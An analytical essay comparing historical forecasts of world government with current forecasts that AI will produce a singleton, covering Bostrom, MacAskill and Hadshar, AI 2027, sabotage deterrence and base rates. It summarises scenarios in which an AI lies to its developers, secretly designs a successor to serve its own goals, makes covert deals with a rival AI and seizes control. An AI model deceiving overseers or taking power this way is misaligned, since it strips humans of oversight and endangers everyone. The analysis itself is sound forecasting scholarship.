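A list of famous failures is weak evidence of how many people made the same mistake. Suppose that in 1950 there were 200 prominent writers on politics, of whom 10 predicted world government by 2000, 40 doubted it and 150 said nothing. Someone who later collected the failed predictions might conclude that intellectuals had been wrong about the future, when only 5% of the writers had made the prediction. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) describes the general problem that people who think long-range forecasting is possible list old forecasts that came true, while people who think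 it impossible list ones that failed.

People doubted that world government would come long before the twentieth century. Koenig-Archibugi quotes Pierre Dubois, a Frenchman who wrote around 1306 that he doubted anyone of sound mind believed a single ruler could govern the whole world. In 1793 the philosopher Condorcet dismissed the universal republic as a "puerile illusion". Niebuhr, Morgenthau and Geyl were all sceptical in the 1940s, and Orwell expected a stalemate between rival powers. Their doubts attract less attention now because the world they expected, one of many separate states, is familiar. But not every opponent of world government counts as a successful forecaster, since some, such as Hannah Arendt, objected mainly that it would be a tyranny.

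Tschoegl and Armstrong report Tetlock's argument that confident, single-minded forecasters, or "hedgehogs", make better television than careful ones but are less accurate. If this was also true of books and lectures in the 1940s, the best-remembered forecasts are probably worse than the average opinion of the time. Averaging tends to help because opposite mistakes cancel out. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95 percent of individual hedgehogs. But averaging the forecasts of only those people who expected world government would not cancel their mistakes, which are all in the same direction.

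The usual list of believers in world government also leaves out Kwame Nkrumah, Jomo Kenyatta, W. E. B. Du Bois and other delegates to the Fifth Pan-African Congress. In 1945 they demanded independence for black Africa, subject to "inevitable world unity and federation". Nkrumah and Kenyatta later led Ghana and Kenya to independence as two new sovereign states.

Tetlock avoided these problems by asking people his questions in advance and counting every answer. Nobody did this for world government in 1950, so the share of informed people who expected one is unknown.

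## Present forecasts that AI will produce a singleton

People who forecast the effects of AI keep better records than Russell's generation did. Some publish probabilities and revise them in public every few months. But nearly all the precise forecasts are about when AI will reach a given level of ability. Few forecasts of who will then be in charge include a probability or a date.

### Bostrom's hypothesis

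In 2005 Bostrom wrote that his singleton hypothesis was "more likely true than not". One of his reasons was that social organisation has long been growing in scale, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now regional alliances. Carneiro extended a similar trend by counting polities, whereas Bostrom counted levels of organisation. Levels are weaker evidence because a new level does not always rule the ones below it, as with the United Nations, which cannot compel a great power.

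He also expected some new technologies to help a singleton. Reliable lie detection, better surveillance and AI could make opposition easy to find, and might keep a singleton in power permanently. Cryptography could work against a singleton, at least one that relied on strong central control.

One of his other two reasons is that a single agency might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology and use it to stop everyone else from catching up. The other is that people might come to want a singleton because separate powers could not solve problems such as arms races or a race to colonise space that wasted resources. He thought a catastrophe could speed this up, much as the world wars had led to the League and the United Nations. He also allowed for "enlightened resistance" if people judged a singleton's drawbacks or dangers too great.

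"More likely than not" is a fairly modest claim for a forecast with no deadline. Even if the chance of a permanent singleton forming were 0.1% a year, one would more likely than not form within 700 years. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis and also think a singleton very unlikely this century.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that how large a lead must be to be decisive depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If this takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second begins, but if it takes decades, several projects can advance side by side. He thought the change would probably be fast.

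A rough calculation shows why speed matters so much. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group in California, put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones. If ability doubles once a year, a seven-month lead makes the leader about 1.5 times as capable as its rival. If ability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 128 times as capable. (This treats ability as a single quantity, and assumes that the rival cannot steal or copy the leader's work.)

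### MacAskill and Hadshar's de facto world government

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar set out the most explicit recent argument in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short research note. It concerns the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people. They think this project could become a world government without anyone having founded one. The argument has four steps:

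1. **The project decides what its AI obeys.** If the builders can control the AI's goals at all, they have to specify whose instructions it follows. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would also rule on unclear cases and approve any changes.
2. **The AI sets off an intelligence explosion.** AI systems take over the research that improves AI, and the project soon has superintelligence.
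3. **The project gains a decisive strategic advantage**, unless others check it quickly. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very fast, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building superintelligence.
4. **The project chooses what happens next.** It could give power back, for example by publishing the AI or handing it to political leaders, but nobody could make it do so.

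MacAskill and Hadshar call the examples in the third step speculative. They also say the outcome depends on the intelligence explosion being fast enough that rivals cannot catch up, and lasting long enough that the resulting AI is far beyond anything others have. It also has to be concentrated, meaning that the project can keep improving its AI without relying on outsiders. A project that still needed new chips from Taiwan would have to keep the Taiwanese willing to supply them. MacAskill and Hadshar say that nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated an intelligence explosion would be, and claim only that the evidence does not rule out a high degree of all three.

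The kind of organisation matters too. They consider a private company the least likely to rule the world, because its government starts with far more force and can monitor it and take it over. A single government's project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips until it shared the AI. A group of governments would be harder to stop, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer strong opponents outside.

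They give no probability for the whole argument, but say that an intelligence explosion is "fairly likely" and that the possibility of a de facto world government is "worth taking pretty seriously". These statements are compatible with quite a low probability. For example, a 70% chance that the builders control their AI, a 40% chance of a large enough explosion if they do, and a 30% chance that nobody checks the project in time would give about an 8% chance of all three. Failure at the first step would not necessarily prevent a singleton, since an AI that escaped its builders' control might become one itself. A project that reached the fourth step might also settle for predominance instead of governing.

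MacAskill and Hadshar take the possibility literally enough to make practical suggestions. They would prefer a coalition of democracies to run the project, under a temporary constitution that its members must renegotiate after some years. Each country's share of the votes would stay fixed, because a country that could create digital citizens might otherwise outvote everyone else. Countries outside the coalition would get large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, partly to discourage them from stealing the AI or attacking the project. MacAskill and Hadshar hold these views weakly, and consider only what would be desirable if the first AGI project might become a world government. MacAskill adds that the note is closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, and that he does not currently plan to continue this research.

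### The two endings of AI 2027

The best-known dated forecast is AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three others published in April 2025. A fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027, and its researchers discover that their best AI, Agent-4, has been lying to them. China's leading project is only a few months behind, and a committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to slow down. The scenario has a separate ending for each choice.

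In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 wins the trust of politicians and generals by giving them excellent advice. Both countries let their AIs direct a huge build-up of robots and weapons. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both countries flourish but actually serves a bargain between the two old AIs. Consensus-1 has no rival, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

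In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. The president forces the five next-largest American projects to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The enlarged committee has ten to twenty members, about half technology executives and half officials, including the president. Its researchers build an AI they can understand and use it to develop a superintelligence that obeys the committee. China's AI, which is not loyal to China, makes a secret deal with the American one.

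Under the treaty that follows, both countries gradually replace their chips, at the same rate, with new ones that can run only a treaty-enforcing AI. Once most of the chips are new, a government that broke the treaty would have to fight its own infrastructure. By about 2030 the AIs have helped overthrow the Chinese government, and countries join a loose federal world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control. The scenario leaves open whether the committee eventually gives up its power to elected institutions or keeps it indefinitely.

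Both endings of AI 2027 produce a singleton. The race ending was written first, as the more plausible continuation. The other was written to describe what would most likely keep humans in control from the same starting point. AI 2027 recommends neither.

Lifland is also less sure that power will end up in one place than the endings suggest. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the host asked how likely a single AI was compared with many. Lifland said he had no strong view, and that Consensus-1 might behave much like two AIs cooperating. He thought a fast intelligence explosion might give one actor a chance to take over the world, or a small group a chance to settle the future between them. Many AIs might exist later, but they would all result from that choice. The host suggested that many AIs might instead trade and respect property rights, because each would expect stronger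 AIs to come after it and would not want to set a precedent for robbing the weak. Lifland doubted this because he thinks intelligence has limits, and an AI near the limit would have no stronger successor to fear.

### How the timetable has moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) traces Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates of when AGI will arrive. It states that they never firmly predicted 2027, although news reports have often treated that year as their firm prediction. Each gave a median date, one they thought as likely to be too early as too late. They defined AGI as AI that at least matches the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

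| When they made the estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The last row is based on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026), which reported that both medians had moved about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than expected. By August 2026 the dates were slightly earlier again. In that month's update, the AI Futures Project judged that AI was advancing at about 70 to 90 percent of the speed in the scenario.

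The August update also made the forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so if a government decided to slow it down, the forecasts would be untested rather than wrong.

So far, events have tested the scenario's technical predictions much more than its political ones. Its authors judged that they did well in predicting that AI would take over much of programming in early 2026. They also predicted that in the middle of the year China would merge its AI projects and put far more resources into catching up, but they see no sign that it has. The scenario's endings depend on later and much larger political changes.

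Not all forecasts in the group now assume a single dominant company. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant scenario, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only a month behind it, which fits the AI industry at the start of 2026 better than a single dominant company does. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, treats the number of leading developers and the speed of progress as the two main uncertainties, and includes both centralised and decentralised futures.

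Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, gives his own odds in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses its potential in some other way, a category that includes both rule by a dictator and nuclear war. Neither number is a probability of a singleton. He doubts that a company could seize power, because its chief executive would need the help of alignment researchers and of security staff whose job is to notice tampering. He worries more about a government takeover. MacAskill and Hadshar rank the two risks in roughly the same way, but they emphasise the force that a government can use against a company, while Alexander emphasises the difficulty of keeping a conspiracy secret.

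### Proposals and ambitions

The same group, the AI Futures Project, published another detailed scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In this scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction, but describes it as plausible enough to aim for. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would have companies in several countries develop AI slowly under a "verified slowdown". Alexander estimates about a 40% chance of a well-designed US-China pause before humans lose the ability to stop AI.

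Plan A would not in itself create a world government. The two governments would check each other's data centres but remain separate, and either could still leave the agreement. The plan would come closer to creating a world government if a joint authority could force both to comply.

Politicians and company leaders more often talk about national leadership in AI. In June 2026 a US Senate committee held a hearing on AI whose title included the phrase "American Dominance". One witness argued in *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) for controls on exports to China to preserve American technological, economic and security advantages. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had gone further in a 2024 essay, where he suggested that a coalition of democracies might turn a lead in AI into a lasting advantage over autocracies. A lasting American or democratic lead would be a form of predominance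 rather than world government. Of these speakers, Vladimir Putin came closest to forecasting a singleton when he told Russian schoolchildren in 2017, in a single sentence, that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

### What the crowds predict

Two forecasting websites have asked large or small crowds about related outcomes, and the answers look very far apart.

By December 2024, 145 forecasters had answered the Metaculus question *Will one government govern 80% of Earth's population and economy by 2100?* Their combined forecast was a 6% probability, with a range of 2% to 16.7%.

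The other question, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, is on Manifold, where people bet play money. "Sufficiently long" means long enough for the superintelligence to become "more powerful than any single government". The market stood at 64% in April 2025, apparently with only 18 traders. It stays open until 2300, and its creator will judge the answer.

The difference between 6% and 64% comes partly from who made the forecasts and partly from the questions. Metaculus asked whether a government would rule a specified share of the world by a deadline. The Manifold question is mostly whether the first superintelligence will surpass every government before someone builds a second one. It does not require that superintelligence to rule anybody. Some possible futures would count as "yes" on one site and "no" on the other.

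| Possible future | Metaculus | Manifold | Singleton? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several companies build superintelligence at about the same time, and a human world government forms in 2090 | Yes | No | Yes, if it can defeat any threat |
| In 2120 the first superintelligence is stronger than any one government, but not than all of them together | No | Yes | No |
| The race ending of AI 2027 | No, because almost nobody is left to govern | Unclear, because the American and Chinese AIs develop so close together | Yes |
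| The slowdown ending of AI 2027 | Probably yes | Probably no, because there are two superintelligences before the treaty | Yes |

The two figures are compatible. Someone could think that a first superintelligence will probably outgrow every government, but that it has less than a one in ten chance of leading to a government over 80% of humanity by 2100. Neither figure is the probability of a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

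The Manifold figure also deserves much less weight. With so few traders, one or two people can move the price a long way, and others have little reason to correct it when the bet may not pay out for centuries. Both figures predate most of the AI progress of 2025 and 2026, so they are poor evidence of what informed people think now.

### Old arguments in new forecasts

Most of these forecasts rest on one of the arguments that people once made for world government.

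| Forecast or proposal | Kind of claim | Date for a singleton | Older argument it resembles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom, 2005 | Prediction, more likely than not | None | Trend, imposition and consent |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Conditional on a large enough lead | None | Imposition |
| MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026 | Conditional, no probability | None | Imposition |
| AI 2027, race ending | Scenario | About 2029 | Imposition by an AI |
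| AI 2027, slowdown ending | Scenario | About 2030 | Imposition, with some consent |
| AI 2040, 2026 | Recommendation | None | Consent |

Imposition is by far the most common route to a singleton in these forecasts. In Burnham's version one country held the decisive weapon, but here the holder could be a company, a coalition or the AI itself. AI 2027 also describes imposition, although its treaties look like consent because the US and Chinese governments both sign them, partly out of fear of war. The AIs settle the real terms in secret, and in the slowdown ending China's government agrees to a deal that leads to its own overthrow.

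Some present forecasts also use the argument from ruin. A summary by the AI 2027 team predicts that the race to superintelligence will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". Like Russell's 1950 list, this forecast says that one of several outcomes will happen. It would fail if the leading country never gained a decisive lead, or gained one and left its rivals alone. Lifland's version is closer to Russell's 1961 argument. He told AXRP that superintelligences might find a way to destroy the world that nothing could defend against, and that even a world with many AIs would therefore probably need much stronger global governance than exists today.

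## How far the old record counts against the AI forecasts

No government has ever ruled the world, which is a reason to doubt that AI will soon produce a world government. The strength of that reason depends mostly on the start date we choose for the record.

### The base rate

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating an unknown chance from a record of past cases, even one with no successes. Applied here, the rule assumes that a world government has the same chance of forming every year. It also assumes that every value of that chance, from 0 to 100%, was equally likely before anyone looked at the record.

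After *n* years without a world government, the rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that one will form in the next year, and so a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that none will. If none does, the chance of getting through the following year without one is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. Multiplying these fractions for *m* years cancels nearly everything and leaves (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance that a world government forms at some point in the next *m* years is therefore

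*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

For the next 25 years, this gives very different answers depending on the starting point.

| Counting from | Years without a world government | Chance in the next 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1945, the first atomic bombs | 81 | 25/107, or about 23% |
| 1901, Wells's *Anticipations* | 125 | 25/151, or about 17% |
| The first states | About 5,000 | 25/5,026, or about 0.5% |

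The 5,000-year count probably gives too low a chance, because for most of that time no ruler could have sent an order to every continent. Counting from 1945 probably gives too high a chance, because the rule starts, before any evidence, with a 50% chance of a world government forming in the first year, and 81 years of evidence do not fully correct for that. A common variant of the rule, which gives more initial weight to very small chances, lowers the 23% to about 13%. Metaculus forecasters gave a 6% chance of a near-global government by 2100, which is what the rule gives if the count starts about 1,200 years ago.

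Someone who expects an AI singleton can object that none of these years is relevant, because nobody had superintelligence then. But with *n* at zero, the rule gives a 96% chance within 25 years, which shows only that the rule is useless without any cases. Another option is to count technologies instead of years. The railway, the aeroplane and the atomic bomb each led some people to think that the world needed a single authority, but none produced one. After three failures, the rule gives the next such technology a one-in-five chance of producing one.

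*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) calls this kind of reasoning the outside view, and notes that it has improved accuracy in some fields but that people who use it rarely justify their choice of cases. Here that choice changes the answer almost fiftyfold, so the base rate can support moderate doubt about an imminent world government but cannot rule one out. The base rate also covers only governments run by people, so it includes no precedent for an AI that ruled by itself.

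### What the failed forecasts add

The failed predictions affect how much weight to give the next expert who announces a world government, but not the base rate, which would be the same if nobody had ever predicted one.

Suppose someone puts the chance of a singleton within 25 years at 5%, and then learns that several eminent people expect one. If such people would predict a singleton in 90% of cases where one was coming and 5% of cases where none was, the estimate should rise to about 49%. If they would predict one in 60% of cases where none was coming, instead of 5%, the estimate should rise only to about 7%. Judging by the 1940s, eminent people predict world government fairly readily when none is coming, so their confidence is weak evidence. But it would lower the estimate below 5% only if they were more likely to predict a singleton when none was coming than when one was.

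AI researchers also have a poor record of predicting dates. Armstrong and colleagues found that predictions of when AI would match human ability varied very widely, and that experts' predictions looked no different from other people's. They also found that it was hard to tell in advance whom to trust. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, would have seemed the most reliable forecasters of their time, but they were badly wrong about how fast AI would progress. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher whom many AI researchers dismissed, was much closer to the truth.

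Armstrong and colleagues conclude that explicit models predict better than expert judgement. This is a reason to check the argument for an AI singleton step by step, starting with whether it would fail for the same reasons as the older predictions of world government.

### Would a rival catch up?

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared that lead with the leads in five other technologies that both superpowers wanted during the Cold War. The second country was about 36 months behind with the hydrogen bomb, 4 months with satellites, 1 month with human spaceflight, 4 months with intercontinental missiles and 60 months with missiles that carried several independently aimed warheads.

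The gaps in AI are at the short end of this range. The gap between the United States and China is about seven months by the AI Futures Project's August 2026 estimate, and the gap between the leading American companies is a month in its variant scenario.

A lead of a few months could still be decisive if progress speeds up enough. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI of human ability takes nine months to reach the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and another three to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its rival reached that point. If the lead were only one month, the rival would be two months past that point when the leader finished, and a month from finishing.

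On these figures, the United States could gain a decisive lead over China without any American company gaining one over its American competitors. The government would then probably have to merge the companies or take control of them for a singleton to form.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticised the idea of a decisive lead, pointing out that the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country which fully automated its AI research could soon leave its rivals far behind. The current gap can't settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on how fast AI improves once AI does the research.

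Spies might also shorten a lead, as Soviet spies did with the atomic bomb. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. A stolen AI is easier to use than a stolen bomb design, since the thief can simply run it. But *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Delaney) gives the counterargument that China has fewer chips, so it might be unable to compete even with the same models.

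A leader may also find it hard to know when its lead has ended. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how the Americans and British discovered the Soviet test by flying aircraft with paper filters that collected radioactive dust. An advance in AI is unlikely to leave such a trace. A leader might therefore hesitate to threaten a rival that could have caught up in secret, or might hurry to act before the rival caught up.

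### Would the advantage be too costly to use?

Bostrom also asked whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to create a singleton. He thought the United States could in theory have tried this in the late 1940s by building many more nuclear bombs and threatening to destroy the industry of any country that tried to make its own. It could instead have given up its nuclear monopoly in exchange for a United Nations with no vetoes and sole control of nuclear weapons, which it partly attempted with the Baruch Plan.

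He gave several reasons why a human organisation might hold back. States rarely gamble everything they have, even for a chance of gaining far more. Leaders follow moral rules and try to live up to their roles, and they know that revolutions often disappoint the people who start them. Conspirators must also fear one another, because if 60 people out of 100 can seize power and exclude the rest, 35 of those 60 can later exclude the other 25. All 100 therefore have some reason to defend the existing rules. Conquest by nuclear war would also have killed an enormous number of people.

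An AI might lack most of these restraints. It might value each additional resource as much as the one before, foresee the results of a takeover better than people could, and act alone, with no fellow conspirators to fear. A human owner would still have moral scruples and limited willingness to take risks, but loyal AI systems could replace the people he would otherwise have to trust.

Bostrom thought a large enough lead would also make conquest far easier. He imagined a country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or could persuade their populations to welcome global unity.

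Bostrom's argument shows only that an AI need not share human restraints. How likely it is to lack them depends on how its developers train it and how well the training works. Developers can try to build restraints in. Delaney raises the possibility that the United States could write into its AI's rules that it must not help overthrow foreign governments, and must block attempts to build a new AI without this safeguard, but he doubts that the United States would restrict itself this way.

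The stronger reply is that the leader in AI would start from a worse position than the United States did in 1945, because its main rivals already have nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable them all. Governments can keep their nuclear command systems off outside networks, and an attack with swarms of tiny drones would probably miss some launchers, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads for retaliation.

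The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez summarises a related argument from two of her guests. Nobody can test a first strike on the real target, so an attacker could hardly ever be confident of complete success, even with AI. A strike that destroyed 95% of 500 warheads would leave 25, enough to destroy many of the attacker's cities.

Rendall and colleagues also report the opposite worry, that AI might find submarines and mobile launchers or make a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such methods, even if a superintelligence devised them. Missile defence lagged behind missiles for eighty years, which supports his view, but humans did all the research on both sides.

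Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let its holder win, from an overwhelming one, which would let it win while losing almost nothing. Bostrom's button is an overwhelming advantage. A holder with only a decisive advantage might not use it. For the United States, a confrontation with China could divert resources from a booming economy and end profitable trade, even without nuclear retaliation.

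### Could AI rule without consent?

Conquerors also need people to govern for them. Military planners often assume that controlling a hostile population takes about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that rate, a world government that nobody wanted would need about 160 million soldiers, several times the number in all the world's armed forces now. The European empires needed far fewer because local soldiers, clerks and tax collectors did much of the governing. When enough of these people stopped cooperating, the empires became too expensive to keep.

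AI could remove this dependence. Machines could guard buildings, watch the population and collect taxes, and a ruler whose economy was almost fully automated would have little to fear from a general strike. Bostrom pointed out that the parts of an AI system need not have preferences of their own, so a rival would find no disgruntled employees to bribe. The largest difference between AI and the atomic bomb is that the bomb did not help anyone govern.

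The difference matters only once enough of the machines exist. Until then people have to build the robots, supply the chips and keep the power stations running, and they can refuse. As Rendall and colleagues report, sceptics stress that even a brilliant idea has to get through procurement and production. Foreign governments would also have strong reason to act during this period, while their consent still mattered.

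Some people might accept an authoritarian world government, but approval of strong leaders is poor evidence that people would welcome a foreign one. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people approved of being governed by a strong leader or by the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral AI project, 31 percent did. These people were presumably thinking of their own countries' leaders and armies. Most colonies wanted independence even when the government that followed was a dictatorship.

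### Sabotage as a substitute

Nuclear deterrence let the great powers avoid war without a common government. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage could similarly deter states from seeking dominance through AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

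The argument starts from the danger that one state's superintelligence would pose to all the others, whether that state controlled it or lost control of it. No promise of good behaviour would reassure its rivals, who would prefer to sabotage the project before it finished. They could probably do so, because the largest data centres are hard to hide or move underground, security at most AI companies is poor, and the best chips come from a fragile supply chain. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to make an all-out bid for superintelligence.

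Hendrycks and Khoja say that states should make their threats in stages, so that a rival can stop before an attack on its data centres. They also want states to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage and to let one another verify compliance. Their example of such an activity is using a huge number of AI systems to develop the next generation without human involvement.

Under MAIM, states would act before a rival had superintelligence, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this early action to American efforts to stop Iran from getting the bomb. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states could agree on something more stable.

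Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps and gives each a probability. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

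There are several reasons for doubt:

- AI improves gradually, so a leader could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work too, since no state has tested exactly how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response.
- Rivals may not know how far a project has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this its main objection. Better inspection would help, but a state that intended to cheat would resist it.
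- The punishment may be too small. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. A thief whose only punishment is to return the goods has little reason not to try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state which kept going would face increasingly severe sabotage and would have to spend heavily on protection.
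- Protection might succeed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that if projects became very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

MAIM is also more demanding than Cold War deterrence, because it requires the state leading in AI to stop a project that state may consider vital. In this respect it resembles Russell's ultimatum to the Soviet Union, but several states could make the threat, and they would want only a halt, not union under one government.

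Other possible substitutes do not require anyone to stop. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller compare these measures with the changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it copes better with accidents and disruption.

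Each of these would work only if the leader's advantage stayed limited. But if they held for several decades, forecasts of a near-term singleton would fail much as Russell's 1950 forecast did.

### The forecasts most like the old failures

The record counts most heavily against predictions that fear of AI will lead states to form a singleton by agreement. Fear of the bomb was widespread in 1946, but it did not make the Soviet Union trust a body in which its rivals held a majority. The United States and China now have a similar problem, since each would have to trust an authority that the other might dominate. Fear may produce narrower agreements, such as a verified slowdown, for which arms control since 1963 is a fairly encouraging precedent.

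Forecasts that say one of a few outcomes must happen deserve nearly as much suspicion. AI 2027 predicts that the race will end in war, a deal or effective surrender, which leaves out a long, uneasy rivalry with several superintelligent AIs, repeated sabotage and no final settlement. Anyone using such a list should at least give this omitted outcome a probability.

Trends in the size of states are weak support for an AI singleton in this century, because the fitted curves point to dates centuries away and the number of states has risen since 1945. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest testing a trend by imagining a slightly different history and asking whether the trend would still hold. If Napoleon had won or the European empires had survived, the curve would look quite different, so it probably depends on accidents as well as any underlying law.

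The old record is least informative about a fast, concentrated lead in AI, because no previous technology has offered everything that such a lead might. The lead would not depend on trust between governments, and a project might achieve it before rivals could respond. In the most extreme case, it would also remove the need for loyal soldiers and officials.

But this forecast runs into the same problem as the American atomic monopoly, which is that a power able to rule the world may not choose to. The United States had a much weaker advantage than the forecasters imagine for AI, but it issued no ultimatum partly because its leaders did not want to. This one case is very little evidence. Laplace's rule would give the next holder of such a monopoly a one in three chance of using it, but that figure mostly reflects how little we know.

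How long the lead lasts also matters. The American nuclear monopoly began and ended under one president. If an American lead in AI lasted through twelve four-year presidential terms, and each term had a 5% chance of an attempt to rule the world, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 46%. If an AI itself held the lead, its choice would depend on its goals, and the behaviour of American presidents would be no guide.

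### How views of history divide opinion about AI

People who agree about how present AI systems work can still disagree completely about where those systems will lead. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, attribute this to different views of technological history. They call those who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists" and those who do not "skeptics". Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Weak skeptics make long-range forecasts but expect slower progress, and strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully make such forecasts.

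Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions. Can anything non-biological be intelligent, and could we recognise it? How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology? Will innovation speed up, stay steady or slow down?

Forecasters who expected progress to keep accelerating and those who expected it to level off have both misjudged growth curves. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal output, predicted that the rate of progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later argued that each technology levels off but the next one takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. His critic Theodore Modis thinks progress as a whole will level off too. But when Modis fitted a curve that levels off to internet use in 2005, he expected use to stop at about 72 percent of people. Fisher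 and Severini report that the American figure has passed 92 percent.

They conclude that the burden of proof is heavier for transformationalists, who need favourable answers to all three questions. This is fair for the strong version, but a forecast of an AI singleton requires less than they suggest. It requires only that one project gets far enough ahead for long enough, which does not depend on a law of history. The AI also does not have to be truly intelligent in a philosopher's sense if it can do the research.

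There is also now some evidence on the third question. Fisher and Severini cite economists who found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year to keep progress steady. That growth is hard to sustain with human researchers but could be easy for a while with AI ones. Rendall and colleagues think AI programming systems may already be starting such a cycle.

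Fisher and Severini argue that belief in AI's power can help to fulfil itself, which is their most important point for comparing old and new forecasts. If governments think that the first country to build AGI will dominate the others, they will spend heavily to be first. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and that President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The forecasts of world government had no comparable effect. Einstein considered world government certain to come, but his belief didn't lead any great power to try to found one. However, belief in AI's power also makes rivals compete harder, which could keep any one of them from getting far ahead.

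### The best case on each side

A sceptic can accept that AI will soon exceed people at nearly everything and still doubt that it will produce a singleton. Great powers have resisted every attempt at domination since 1494, and those that now fear an AI monopoly have nuclear weapons, spies and the means to attack data centres. The leader in AI would have to overcome all these defences at once, with methods it could not fully test, and then decide that ruling the world was worth the risk. Forecasters who were right about a new machine have repeatedly misjudged what governments would do with it. On this view, the most likely result is a more dangerous version of the present world, in which several powers have superintelligence.

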